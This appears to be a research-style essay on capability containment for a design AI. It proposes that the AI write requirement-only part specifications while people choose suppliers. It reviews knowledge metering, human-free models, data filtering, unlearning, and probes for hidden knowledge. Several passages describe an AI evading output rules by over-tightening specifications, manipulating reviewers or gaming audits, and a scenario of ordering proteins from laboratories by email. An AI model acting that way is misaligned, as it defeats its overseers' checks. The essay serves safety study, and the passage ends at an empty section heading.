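# Functional part specifications from a design AI, with human implementers choosing the parts

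## A design AI that states requirements and leaves the parts to people

A functional part specification describes a part by its requirements, such as the load it must carry, how long it must last, the space it must fit into and how much its dimensions may vary, and leaves open which product to buy. Engineers and purchasing departments routinely write such specifications for each other. An AI system that designs machines could write them too, and leave people to choose every actual part. The Design AI would produce the engineering design but buy and build nothing, and the Implementer would be the person or firm that turns the design into a physical object. The hope is to get useful engineering from a system that knows little about suppliers, prices and markets, and would therefore find it harder to act in the world without people.

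### One bearing, four descriptions

A ball bearing is a ring of steel balls that lets a shaft turn in its housing with little friction. Rubix's *Deep groove ball bearing SKF 6305 TN9/C3*, a distributor's product page, lists one such bearing under the maker SKF's number 6305 TN9/C3, Rubix's stock number 102A8923 and a barcode number. Each of these is a catalog number, a supplier's identifier for one product.

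Without the maker's name and the suffix, the part number is 6305, which an industry standard defines and many suppliers use for the same type of part. The 6 stands for a single-row deep groove ball bearing and the 3 for a series of outside diameters. The last two digits, times five, give the bore in millimetres, so 05 means a 25 mm shaft, according to *SKF bearing designation* from the distributor Coolen Bearings. According to *Bearing Designations*, a guide from the Japanese manufacturer NSK, the basic number follows international and Japanese standards, while the codes after it may be unique to one maker. It is therefore safer to use 6305 with different suppliers than to use the suffix TN9.

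Bearings with the same designation will fit the same hole but may perform differently. Schaeffler's *6305 Deep groove ball bearing* and SKF's *6305 NR Deep groove ball bearing with snap ring* both list a bore of 25 mm, an outside diameter of 62 mm and a width of 17 mm. The dynamic load rating, which engineers use to calculate a bearing's life under load, is 23.8 kN for Schaeffler's bearing and 23.4 kN for SKF's snap-ring version. The published fatigue load limits differ much more, at 780 N for Schaeffler's and 490 N for SKF's.

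A standard bearing designation reflects economics as well as geometry. The introduction to ISO's *Rolling bearings* (2017), the international size table for radial bearings, says the aim is to restrict the number of sizes "just enough to ensure economic production" while leaving enough for users. A system that has memorised the table has therefore learned something about which sizes industry finds worth making, even if it has never encountered the name of a manufacturer such as SKF.

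The other two descriptions don't name a specific part. A parametric requirement gives numbers and limits for the part's properties. A functional requirement gives only the duty, so the implementer can even choose between a ball bearing and a plain sleeve. The loads and limits in the lower half of this table are illustrative.

| Level | Wording | Presupposes about suppliers | Presupposes about standards | Presupposes about prices |
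|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalog number | SKF 6305 TN9/C3 | One particular firm makes this product and still sells it | The common numbering, plus that firm's own suffixes | This product is worth its price against its rivals |
| Standard designation | 6305 deep groove ball bearing | Several firms make the type | The common size table and numbering | Sizes in the table are economic to produce |
| Parametric requirement | Rolling bearing for a 25 mm shaft, outside diameter at most 65 mm, width at most 20 mm, dynamic load rating at least 20 kN | Nothing | A shared definition of load rating | Nothing, if the limits come from the design and not from a size table |
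| Functional requirement | Support a shaft under a 2 kN radial load at 1,500 r/min for 10,000 hours | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Standard designations and parametric requirements are less distinct than they appear in the table. A requirement for a bearing of exactly 25 × 62 × 17 mm describes a 6305 without naming it, and a Design AI that keeps producing such sets of standard dimensions has evidently seen the bearing size table.

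### How the arrangement runs

Suppose a warehouse needs a short conveyor. People describe the task in physical terms, giving the kilograms to move per hour, the slope, the available floor space and the electrical supply. The Design AI returns a design with the geometry and materials of each part to be made and a parametric or functional requirement for each part to be bought. Engineers review the design. The Implementer then picks a bearing, a motor and a belt from catalogs to meet the requirements, and builds the conveyor.

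Some requirements will be impossible or too expensive to meet. For example, no bearing within the width limit may carry the load, or the only one that does may cost more than the rest of the conveyor. The Implementer reports the problem in the same physical terms, for instance by asking for three more millimetres of width, and the Design AI revises the requirement. If the Implementer instead pastes in a page of products and prices, the Design AI receives the catalog information it was meant to work without.

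Purchasing departments already use documents that state required results and how to verify them, which they call performance specifications. Buyers normally use them because they want suppliers to compete or want to leave room for a better idea than their own. The design AI's specifications take the same form for an unusual reason, which is to limit what the AI knows.

### A rule about output, or a limit on knowledge

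A Design AI may name no products because a rule forbids it or because it has none to name, and the safety claim is very different in the two cases.

An output rule forbids the AI to name products, regardless of what it knows. A developer could add one to an existing language model in an afternoon, using an instruction and a filter for brand names and part numbers. A person then has to choose a product for each requirement before anything is ordered, and may notice something odd. But the rule restricts only what appears in the document, so the AI can still use everything it knows about suppliers while writing it. It could set limits so tight that only one firm's product meets them, leaving the Implementer no real choice. The rule also offers little protection if someone connects the same model to an email account for another purpose.

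A knowledge restriction keeps information about products and suppliers out of the AI's training data and inputs, so that whatever the AI might try, it would have to do it without knowing who sells what. That protection should survive a lapse in the output rule or the theft of the model, at least until the thief connects the model to a search engine. The restriction takes far more work to set up than an output rule, since a model trained on the open web has probably read the bearing catalogs. It is also harder to verify. Anyone can check a design for product names, but if a model doesn't mention suppliers, that is weak evidence that it doesn't know about them. Experiments on filtering training data are therefore very important to the stronger claim that the AI lacks this knowledge.

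A developer can restrict both what a design AI outputs and what it knows. An output rule alone is mostly good procurement practice, and nearly all the older proposals behind this arrangement concern what a system knows.

### Drexler's metered specialists

The fullest of them is *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. K. Eric Drexler asked how people might use superintelligent problem-solvers before anyone had worked out how to control superintelligent agents. He deliberately assumed a difficult situation in which AI systems have become good enough to improve AI systems, nobody can read their contents, commercial pressure guarantees that people will use them, and no full solution to the control problem is ready.

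His remedy starts by separating the ability to learn from the things a system has learned. MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly one can write something down. Drexler would have a capable AI rewrite a learning system to be as small as possible, on condition that the result can still master a set of test subjects once somebody teaches them. In his notation:

`Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI`

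The first argument is the system that does the rewriting, and the second is the system it rewrites. The metric rewards smallness, subject to performance on the tasks. Facts take up a lot of space and a teacher can supply them later, so rewarding smallness should remove them, including vocabulary. Drexler expects it to remove any plans directed at the outside world too, because a specific plan contains many specific facts that a general learner doesn't need. He presumes that the remaining knowledge would fall within the formal sciences, such as mathematics, logic and statistics.

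The nearly empty learner is then trained on a curriculum that people have audited. Drexler calls this control over information inputs knowledge metering, and it is the closest his report comes to hiding a supplier catalog. One copy of the learner might study the joint structural, mechanical, thermal and aerodynamic problems of hypersonic aircraft, but not language, politics or geophysics. After this training, a further round of distillation can reduce the specialist to what its job requires and remove its ability to learn. The system's opacity matters less under this approach because people can keep a record of what a model was taught even if they cannot read what it contains.

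The record of inputs is not quite enough to show what a system knows, because a clever system also infers things it wasn't given. Drexler thinks some contingent facts, such as vocabulary, can't be inferred from unrelated sources. He is much less confident about samples of informal knowledge about the world, and writes that how much a system could infer from them "may be extraordinarily hard to judge".

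Drexler also proposes controls on what passes in and out while the system works. A specialist would have a fixed interface that accepts task descriptions and returns results in the notation of its field. One of his examples of such notation is "physical engineering specifications". The interface would let through a parametric requirement for a bearing but not a message to a sales office. Since every task carries some information about the world it came from, a specialist could begin each task from the same stored state and carry nothing over from the last one. Drexler notes that this also makes behavior consistent and debugging easier. Resetting is useful for a Design AI because a system that remembered several hundred reports from Implementers about bearings they could not find might have a decent picture of the bearing market.

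An appendix applies the scheme to engineering, with separate modules for conversing with users and for doing the engineering. Users talk to what Drexler calls a chat-and-sketch bot, which turns the conversation into annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria. A specification generator converts these into a formal, essentially physical description of the task. Design generators then propose candidates, and design evaluators score them against physical constraints with the help of a simulation server. Another module translates in the opposite direction and can report to the user that some requirements are ambiguous or inconsistent, or that no design can satisfy them.

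The catalog in the diagram holds the system's own past designs, not products to buy. A curator module stores designs that are novel and perform well, preferably in a general form with adjustable parameters, and the generators draw on them later. This lets a system that keeps restarting from a fixed state accumulate engineering knowledge, but nothing else.

Drexler's specification generator describes the task before design begins, whereas a Design AI needs one that states requirements for the parts people must get from outside once the design is finished. Drexler does not discuss who would get them.

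Drexler's report is an architectural sketch with no experiments, and he accepts that his techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, since someone could assemble narrow specialists into a system with broad and unconstrained abilities. He also concedes that means-ends analysis forms a continuum that includes both circuit design and strategic planning. This second concession seems more troublesome for a Design AI. A system that can work out which of forty parts to change so that a gearbox survives is doing something somewhat like planning, and it would still do so without a supplier list.

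### Leaving people out of the model

Drexler's approach controls how much a system knows about the world in general, while Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, focus on what it knows about people. They define a human model as any model a system learns of human preferences, approval, thought or behavior, and they argue that researchers should put more effort into safe advanced systems that have none.

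Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that audits are more informative when an AI system has no model of people. Suppose a system designs the mass transit network for a new city. Engineers try it on invented city data, and the proposals look sensible and come with supporting metrics. If the system has no model of people, it could not have aimed for the engineers' approval, so a design that looks good is fair evidence of a design that is good. If it does have such a model, it may have optimized partly for approval, and the review will not catch designs that win approval without being good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a test, which measures knowledge well when a student has learned the material but rather badly when the student has learned past test papers. In their terms, a human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the judgment of the people who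 check them, so the check is less independent.

Removing the human model does not entirely solve this problem. When reviewers reject a design that looks wrong, adjust the system and try again, the process still favors designs that fool reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, not every time the system searches for an answer.

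They also expect mistakes to do less damage. Suppose a programming error flips the sign of a system's objective, so that it pursues the opposite of what its builders intended. If the objective was an abstract puzzle, the system would probably just be bad at puzzles, but if it encoded human values, the outcome could be close to the worst possible. A system with an accurate psychological model of its operators can also more easily find loopholes they overlook, or manipulate them.

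Only part of this carries over to suppliers. A system could know the price of every bearing on the market and still have no idea how to persuade an engineer, because a price list doesn't model anyone's mind. The audit argument does apply to a limited extent. An Implementer may find that no part on the market meets a requirement, or that the only parts that do are normally used in something quite different from a conveyor. Either finding is a check based on information the Design AI never had.

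Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several difficulties and do not present their case as decisive. Somebody has to turn a useful task into a precise one that makes no reference to people, and explicit specifications tend to leave out things that people care about. A specification can also reveal information about people indirectly. A transit network is for passengers, and it is hard to specify one without implying a good deal about them. Much ordinary engineering has the same problem, since even a door handle has to suit a hand. Modeling people may also be the best way to perform well on many tasks.

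*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) cites their argument and examines a similar concrete proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect what a model computes internally, to make sure it isn't modeling anything outside that domain. The expected benefit is a powerful technical problem-solver that is much less able to trick people.

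Hubinger doubts that the sandbox is enough, because a model that considers only technical problems might still create another model that considers other things. He sees two possible fixes. Developers could try to prevent the model from becoming an optimizer, meaning a system that internally searches for ways to achieve some objective. Or they could make sure that any optimizer inside it is myopic, meaning that it chooses its output by a fixed standard and not by the output's later consequences. The second option looks more realistic for a Design AI, because engineering design is search almost by definition.

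Hubinger also has doubts about two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could train a system this way without losing that lead. In 2020 he could point to progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but he thought it unclear how well such methods would scale on hard problems compared with language modeling. Since then, the strongest systems in mathematics and programming have come to be general language models, trained on text full of people and products, which counts against the narrow approach. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do what people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger calls this perhaps one of the biggest obstacles, since a restriction to technical problems could "massively limit" the system's usefulness, though he adds that the gains from something like protein folding or nanotechnology might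 be large enough to make up for it.

STEM AI could not help make other AI systems safe, because its own safety depends on never thinking about people or what they want. Hubinger worries that it might therefore produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making that AI more likely to be aligned, that is, to pursue what people intend. A Design AI has the same problem, because a better computer chip could make advanced AI easier to build whether or not the chip's designer knew who sells the components.

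### Why hide the suppliers

This arrangement combines ideas from Drexler, Kumar and Garrabrant, and Hubinger with ordinary procurement practice. None of them proposes a Design AI that writes part requirements for people to fill, or singles out suppliers as the thing to hide.

The case for hiding suppliers from a design AI is that it needs to know about them to carry out a plan. A system that knows only physics can work out what kind of pump would do a job, but one that also knows which firm stocks the pump, what it costs and whether the firm ships to strangers is closer to getting it. In one familiar AI-risk scenario, a system designs proteins, emails the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and finds someone who can be paid or fooled into mixing the vials that arrive. Designing the proteins takes the most ingenuity, but the plan also requires ordinary knowledge of which laboratories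 take orders by email and deliver by courier.

Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* addresses the same middle step, arguing for securing DNA synthesis because safeguards on AI models are imperfect. That puts the control at the supplier, who can refuse an order. Hiding suppliers puts the control at the AI, and there is no obvious reason not to have both.

In a tamer example of an AI going from supplier knowledge to stocked goods, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. They instructed it to make a profit by stocking products from wholesalers. According to Anthropic, its tools included web search for researching products and email for requesting physical labor and, within the experiment, contacting wholesalers. The shop lost money, and Anthropic's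 *Project Vend* (2025) reports that staff goaded the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The Decoder reported that the business became profitable with newer models and a more elaborate set-up, but also reported deep flaws in the agents' autonomy.

Running an office shop is very different from causing a catastrophe, and this system had a budget, an instruction to trade and people to stock the shelves. Knowledge of products was only one of the things it relied on, and it could look that up when needed. Hiding suppliers therefore makes sense only if the developers also withhold the search tool, the email account and the money. Even then, a Design AI whose drawings people reliably build can affect the world through the Implementer without a catalog.

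## Deciding what the AI should not know, and keeping it out

A parts catalog mixes facts that a designer needs with facts that only a buyer needs, so the people setting up a Design AI have to sort the entries before they remove any. For each kind, they can ask whether a design needs it, whether it would help the AI act in the world, and whether the AI could work it out if it were removed. The answers in this table are judgments, and someone designing ships or microchips might change several of them.

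| What the catalog lists | Does design need it? | Does it help action in the world? | Can a system infer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product names and numbers | No | Yes, an order usually needs one | No |
| Suppliers | No | Yes, a buyer has to contact one | No |
| Locations | No | Yes, they affect shipping and which laws apply | Only from clues such as delivery times |
| Prices | Only to trade cost against performance | Yes, for any plan with a budget | Roughly, from material and labor |
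| Lead times | Only when there is a deadline | Yes, for any plan with a schedule | Barely |
| Stock sizes | Not for the part to work, but often for it to be cheap | A little | Partly, where sizes follow a rule |
| Property ranges | Yes | A little | Partly, from physics and materials data |

Product names, suppliers and locations can be withheld from the AI with little loss, because no calculation in mechanics uses them. Withholding prices and lead times does more harm to the design. A designer who doesn't know that titanium costs more than steel will use titanium wherever it saves weight. People can partly fix this by giving the AI a ranking of materials from cheap to expensive, which is much less useful for placing an order than a price list would be.

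The Design AI should still be given property ranges. If it doesn't know how strong bolts can be, it will specify bolts that nobody can make, and a table of attainable strengths without makers' names is little help to anyone trying to buy a bolt. Stock sizes are a harder decision, because designers want them but a list of them reveals something about industry. A capable system may also be able to guess some of them without the list.

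### Part numbers and preferred numbers

Withholding a fact is pointless if the system can reconstruct it. The safest facts to withhold are contingent ones, which depend on history or convention and cannot be derived from physics or mathematics. Drexler's example is vocabulary. A system that had to guess a dictionary would not know whether to produce Chinese, English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language. He applies the same reasoning to the historical facts that fill most academic fields, and to chemistry where it depends on measured quantities such as the mass of the electron.

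A Design AI still needs plenty of contingent knowledge. For example, it needs to know the strength of a steel, which engineers measure rather than derive. Whether a fact is contingent affects how well withholding it will work, but doesn't settle whether a developer should withhold it.

A supplier's part number is almost entirely arbitrary. Rubix's stock number for the bearing in the earlier example, 102A8923, can't be deduced from knowledge of steel, friction or geometry. Even a system that knew the pattern (three digits, a letter, four digits) would have 260 million possibilities to choose from. The standard designation, 6305, is easier to infer because its last two digits encode the bore. Anyone who knows the coding rule can work out the "05" from a 25 mm shaft without having seen that bearing in a catalog.

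Series of sizes are more predictable still. Manufacturers often space sizes by what engineers call preferred numbers, and the R10 series is a common choice. It divides each factor of ten into ten equal ratios:

`size(k) = 10^(k/10), for k = 0, 1, 2, ...`

Each size is therefore about 1.26 times the one before. After rounding, the series runs 1.00, 1.25, 1.60, 2.00, 2.50, 3.15, 4.00, 5.00, 6.30, 8.00, and then repeats at ten times those values. With equal ratios, a buyer who needs slightly more than one size offers never has to accept more than about 26% too much. A system working out how to cover a wide range with few sizes could arrive at equal ratios on its own, but it would have to guess that people chose ten steps, started from 1 and rounded 3.162 to 3.15.

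The guess also has to be right for the specific part. A 6305 bearing measures 25 × 62 × 17 mm, and the nearest R10 values are 25, 63 and 16. A system that had the series but not the bearing table would get the bore right and the other two dimensions wrong, and a 63 mm hole is too large for a 62 mm bearing. Stock sizes show why Drexler found it hard to judge how much a system could infer. Some sizes follow a rule, others nearly follow one, and a system with a few examples might work out which are which.

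An experiment on chess models gives some idea of how much the difference matters. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on records of games but withheld the training signal for replies to check, so the models never learned directly from the moves players made when their king was under attack. They then restored the signal and measured how much text the models needed to learn to reply to check. As a control, they scrambled the move labels with one fixed permutation, which left a rule that was equally complicated but arbitrary.

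Untrained models needed the same amount of text, to within 6%, to learn the true chess rule as the scrambled one. Models that had already learned the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much text for the scrambled rule as for the true one, so knowing chess helps a great deal with a rule that makes sense in chess. If the same holds for parts, a good engineering model will learn sensible sizes and load ratings from a few examples, but it will have to learn stock numbers more nearly by rote.

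### Why an output rule withholds nothing

An output rule does not change a model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and store what the model learned. If the weights hold the dimensions of the 6305 bearing, the model can still set a maximum outside diameter of 62 mm, that bearing's size, without using a brand name.

Developers have tried much stronger measures than an instruction, with limited success. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal processing of a forbidden subject becomes scrambled. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller body of text) using Wikipedia text unrelated to that subject, and the suppression quickly stopped working. An instruction in a prompt should be easier to get around than circuit breaking.

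### Models that have already read the catalogs

Anyone who wants a capable Design AI today would probably start from a general language model, but the training data for those models very likely included parts catalogs, because distributors publish them online and the programs that gather training data collect them. This is a serious objection to starting from an existing model. A developer who accepts it can try to remove the knowledge afterwards, train a new model on filtered data, or train a narrow model only on physics and simulation results.

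Removing knowledge after training, usually called unlearning, is the cheapest option and the least reliable. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared filtering with RMU, a leading unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representations of a subject toward a random direction. They removed medical knowledge with each method, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the RMU model needed one-thirteenth as much text to recover as a model trained with their strictest filter.

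Unlearning can also delete a fact but leave behind other facts that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this superficial unlearning, and calls unlearning "deep" only when the remaining facts no longer imply the deleted one. For example, a developer might make a model forget that a 6305 bearing has a 25 mm bore but leave the coding rule that implies it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists six kinds of reasoning path by which a model might reach a supposedly unlearned fact, including chains of linked facts and general rules applied to a single case, both of which are common in parts catalogs.

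A narrow model avoids the problem because nobody has to remove anything from it. Protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, show that such systems can be useful. The equivalent for a Design AI would learn from shapes, loads and simulated stresses. People would need a separate interface to translate their requests into its notation, as in Drexler's scheme. This approach looks practical for a bracket or a heat sink, where a simulator can score every attempt. But a general language model has a large advantage in designing a whole machine, which involves many kinds of parts and many loosely stated purposes.

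A method between filtering and unlearning is to steer everything about one subject into a dedicated part of the model during training, then delete that part before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) did this with biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a model's Wikipedia training text. Hostile fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore the biology, the same as for a strictly filtered model. A company could keep the complete version for purchasing and give the reduced one to its designers, though someone would have to guard the complete version.

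### What filtering removes and what it damages

Filtering training data has the most evidence behind it, but none of the main experiments concerns parts catalogs. In those experiments, researchers removed data on medicine, viral proteins or biology relevant to weapons, and used models that were small by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues report that several leading developers mention filtering harmful material from their training data but don't say precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

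O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They listed terms typical of documents on dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase, and only about 5% of that phase's documents were removed. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

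The filtered models scored at chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers saw no loss in general knowledge, physical common sense or reading comprehension.

A blocklist of manufacturers would be easy to write, but using it to remove whole documents would discard useful text along with the catalog details. A good article on why a pump failed may mention two bearing makers in passing, and a Design AI should read the rest of it. Leaving such articles in is also risky. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Part numbers appear in engineering text in much the same way, so a Design AI could learn them too.

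Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and used a classifier to mark the medical passages. In one version, the model could read the marked tokens but did not learn to predict them. In a stricter version, they replaced the tokens with a blank marker. The largest model trained this stricter way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent reduction was only about 30 times. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical examination questions, but did only slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other sciences or the humanities.

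The small loss in biology matters more for catalogs than the clean results elsewhere. Biology is the field closest to medicine, and the field closest to a bearing catalog is mechanical engineering, the one subject a Design AI can't do without. A filter that damages only the nearest field would therefore still make the AI worse at design.

Filtering a subject out of training data can leave knowledge of neighboring subjects intact, at least in a narrow model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Their widest filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins, took out 4.8% of the entries. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and this effect grew with model size, while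 prediction error on other proteins barely changed.

When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the damage stayed mostly within those families. This makes filtering more selective, but it also makes more work for whoever writes the filter. If the same holds for catalogs, removing bearings will do little to reduce what the AI knows about pumps, and a developer will have to find every class of product that should be kept out.

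Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of all tokens, from the training text of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. Once every 50 training steps, they also took a step in reverse on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. This harmed performance outside medicine more than filtering alone did. In the largest model, filtering alone raised the error on biology questions by 0.44 compared with an unfiltered model, while filtering with suppression raised it by 0.59. On general questions, the increases were 0.03 and 0.16.

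### How cheaply the knowledge comes back

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the forbidden biology, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also questions whether the missing information alone explains the resistance.

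Maiwald and colleagues restored their own largest protein model for less than $80. Glarou and Jaggi made recovery harder. Their largest model needed 2.09 million tokens to match an unfiltered model's performance on medical papers, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed with filtering alone. That is still only the length of perhaps fifteen or twenty novels, and about 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model.

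These studies found opposite trends as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their original training text to recover. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share rose with size in protein models, apparently because filtering had left the larger models with more to recover. Both studies used models too small to show what would happen in a system capable of designing a gearbox.

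O'Brien and colleagues hope that attackers will struggle to get good data. They note that one collection of hazardous-knowledge texts and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, even though it was a fairly harmless stand-in for truly hazardous material. That obstacle hardly exists for catalogs, because suppliers give them away and welcome bulk downloads.

Fine-tuning can also restore excluded knowledge without anyone intending harm. A company that fine-tunes its Design AI on thirty years of its own projects to teach it the house style will also teach it who the company's usual suppliers are. Someone therefore has to filter the company archive as carefully as the original training data. Later training is not dangerous in itself, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did not regain the missing biology from fine-tuning on unrelated text.

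Excluded knowledge can get back in even more easily through the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models questions together with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the passage, but no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage. A search tool would therefore give a Design AI immediate access to the catalogs again, and a careless reply from an Implementer could reveal a small part of what they contain.

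### Piecing together what the filter removed

A filter can remove every statement of a fact and still leave enough clues to infer it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers gave five well-known cities meaningless names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements about their distances and directions from places at least 2,000 km away. No single statement identified a city, but the models could often say which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning. They consistently beat a baseline that measured how often the same answers came up for differently numbered cities.

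A shipping table would offer a similar clue. If the training data gives delivery times from an anonymous "Supplier 17" to fifty named cities, a model might work out roughly where Supplier 17 is. Replacing supplier names with codes is therefore a poor substitute for deleting the table.

Models in these experiments did not reliably infer facts they had not been told. The city study found that success varied and that smaller models did worse on complicated patterns. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that every model it tested had limited ability to combine facts from training into new knowledge, even when the facts appeared side by side in the training text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) taught models facts about invented chatbots, then tested whether they could identify which chatbot had produced some sample replies. GPT-4o could do this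 for some behaviors, but the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of being able to. These failures are only mildly reassuring, because stronger models generally did better and today's models are far stronger than any of those tested.

Models can also guess missing entries from similar ones that remain. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model never trained on a set of target facts still answered many of the questions about them correctly. The paper attributes this to the similarity between the removed examples and the ones left in. A bearing table would be particularly vulnerable, since a model that has seen the rows for 6304 and 6306 can make a good guess at the row for 6305. Removing a whole table is therefore safer than removing selected rows.

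*Under the Influence* (2026) found that filtering out the text that supported a set of facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only 3.7 percentage points in one training corpus and 3.2 in another. These small drops may understate how well filtering would hide suppliers, because the test was multiple choice. A model can often reject wrong options without knowing the right answer, and the paper describes filtered models correctly picking "Prague" for the Czech Republic where the unfiltered model had failed. A supplier's stock number would be much harder to identify by elimination.

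Most real filters will miss some catalog text, and Marosi and Antal offer a way to estimate what that does. Suppose a developer keeps a fraction *f* of the training signal for a skill. Marosi and Antal compare models that are equally good at everything else and find that the odds of a correct answer are a weighted average:

`odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)`

Here odds(1) is the odds for a model that kept the whole signal, and odds(0) is the odds for a model that kept none, which shows how much the model infers from the rest of its training. For replies to check, late in training, odds(0) was about 1.5% of odds(1). A perfect filter would therefore leave the odds at about 1.5% of their full value, and a filter that missed a tenth of the material would leave them at about 11%. Most of that 11% comes from the missed material rather than from inference, so improving such a filter is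 worthwhile.

The same formula fitted country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter model without adjustment. That is encouraging for catalogs, since a country's capital is about as contingent as a supplier's address. Marosi and Antal had to adjust the formula for other skills, including Othello and molecular notation. They also left the withheld text in the models' input and only stopped the models from learning to predict it, so a model that never saw a catalog might know less than the formula implies.

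### Where catalog knowledge hides in engineering data

Removing distributors' websites is the easy part. Much of what they contain also turns up in material that a developer would otherwise want a Design AI to study:

- Computer-aided design (CAD) libraries contain ready-made models of bolts, bearings and motors, many supplied free by their makers. Part numbers survive in file names and part properties even when nobody can see them on the screen.
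- Textbooks reprint tables of bearing sizes, belt sections and steel beams. Worked examples often end by rounding the answer up to the next size in the table, so a model that reads enough of them learns the table.
- Engineering drawings name approved suppliers in their notes and call for standard threads. They also show the holes that bought parts fit into.
- A bill of materials lists every part in a product, often with the supplier, part number and unit cost. It is best to delete the whole document and write a list of requirements in its place.
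- Simulation files may describe materials by trade name, or contain a motor's performance curve copied from one maker's data sheet.
- Maintenance manuals and failure reports say which replacement to order, and sometimes which one to avoid.

The holes are the hardest to deal with, because deleting words does not change them. A drawing with a 25 mm shaft in a 62 mm housing identifies the missing bearing almost as well as its part number would. Scaling the whole drawing by a random amount doesn't help much, since the ratio between the two diameters stays the same. A developer could vary the dimensions separately and rerun the simulation to check that each altered design still works. That would take computing time and might produce some odd-looking machines, but the model would learn how shafts and housings behave without learning which sizes people stock.

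### Probing a model for catalog knowledge

The simplest test is to ask the model for the load rating of a named bearing, the town where a supplier has its warehouse or the meaning of a maker's suffix. Testers should include invented part numbers as a control, because a model that confidently gives a load rating for a bearing that doesn't exist is guessing, and some of its correct answers may be guesses too.

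Multiple-choice questions need particular care. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a standard four-option biology test, where chance is 25%. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never showed the model the options together, and compared the probability the model assigned to each one. Both precautions would work for catalogs, where a load rating of 23.4 kN looks more like a real entry than 20 kN.

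A model under an output rule may decline to answer, so testers should also look at its designs. They can give it several hundred shaft problems with slightly different loads and plot the dimensions it specifies. A system that calculates each size from the load should produce a fairly smooth spread. If the outside diameters bunch at 62 mm and the widths at 17 mm, the model has probably seen the bearing table. Bunching at 60 mm would be much weaker evidence, because a model that had not seen the table might also round to 60. Repeating the test in inches also helps, because rounding would shift the peaks to different sizes, while memory of the table would not.

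Fine-tuning a copy of the model can show whether knowledge is absent or suppressed. If the copy starts producing part numbers after a few thousand steps of training on unrelated text, the model already contained them. Testers can also adapt Marosi and Antal's scrambled control by training one copy on real stock numbers and another on the same numbers shuffled among the products. If the first copy learns much faster than the second, the model's earlier training probably included the real pairings. This test works best with arbitrary numbers, because real sizes and load ratings make physical sense, so even a model that was never trained on them might learn them faster than shuffled ones.

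A model's ability to recognize catalog text is not evidence that it knows the contents. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still tell medical tokens from others almost as well as unfiltered models, even though they had lost most of their medical knowledge. A Design AI might similarly recognize a part number without knowing what it refers to.

Passing these probes is weaker evidence than failing them, because testers can only find knowledge they think to look for. Engineers writing the questions will tend to ask about dimensions and load ratings, while someone who has worked in purchasing is more likely to ask which distributor delivers on a Saturday.

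## Writing a part requirement without naming a part

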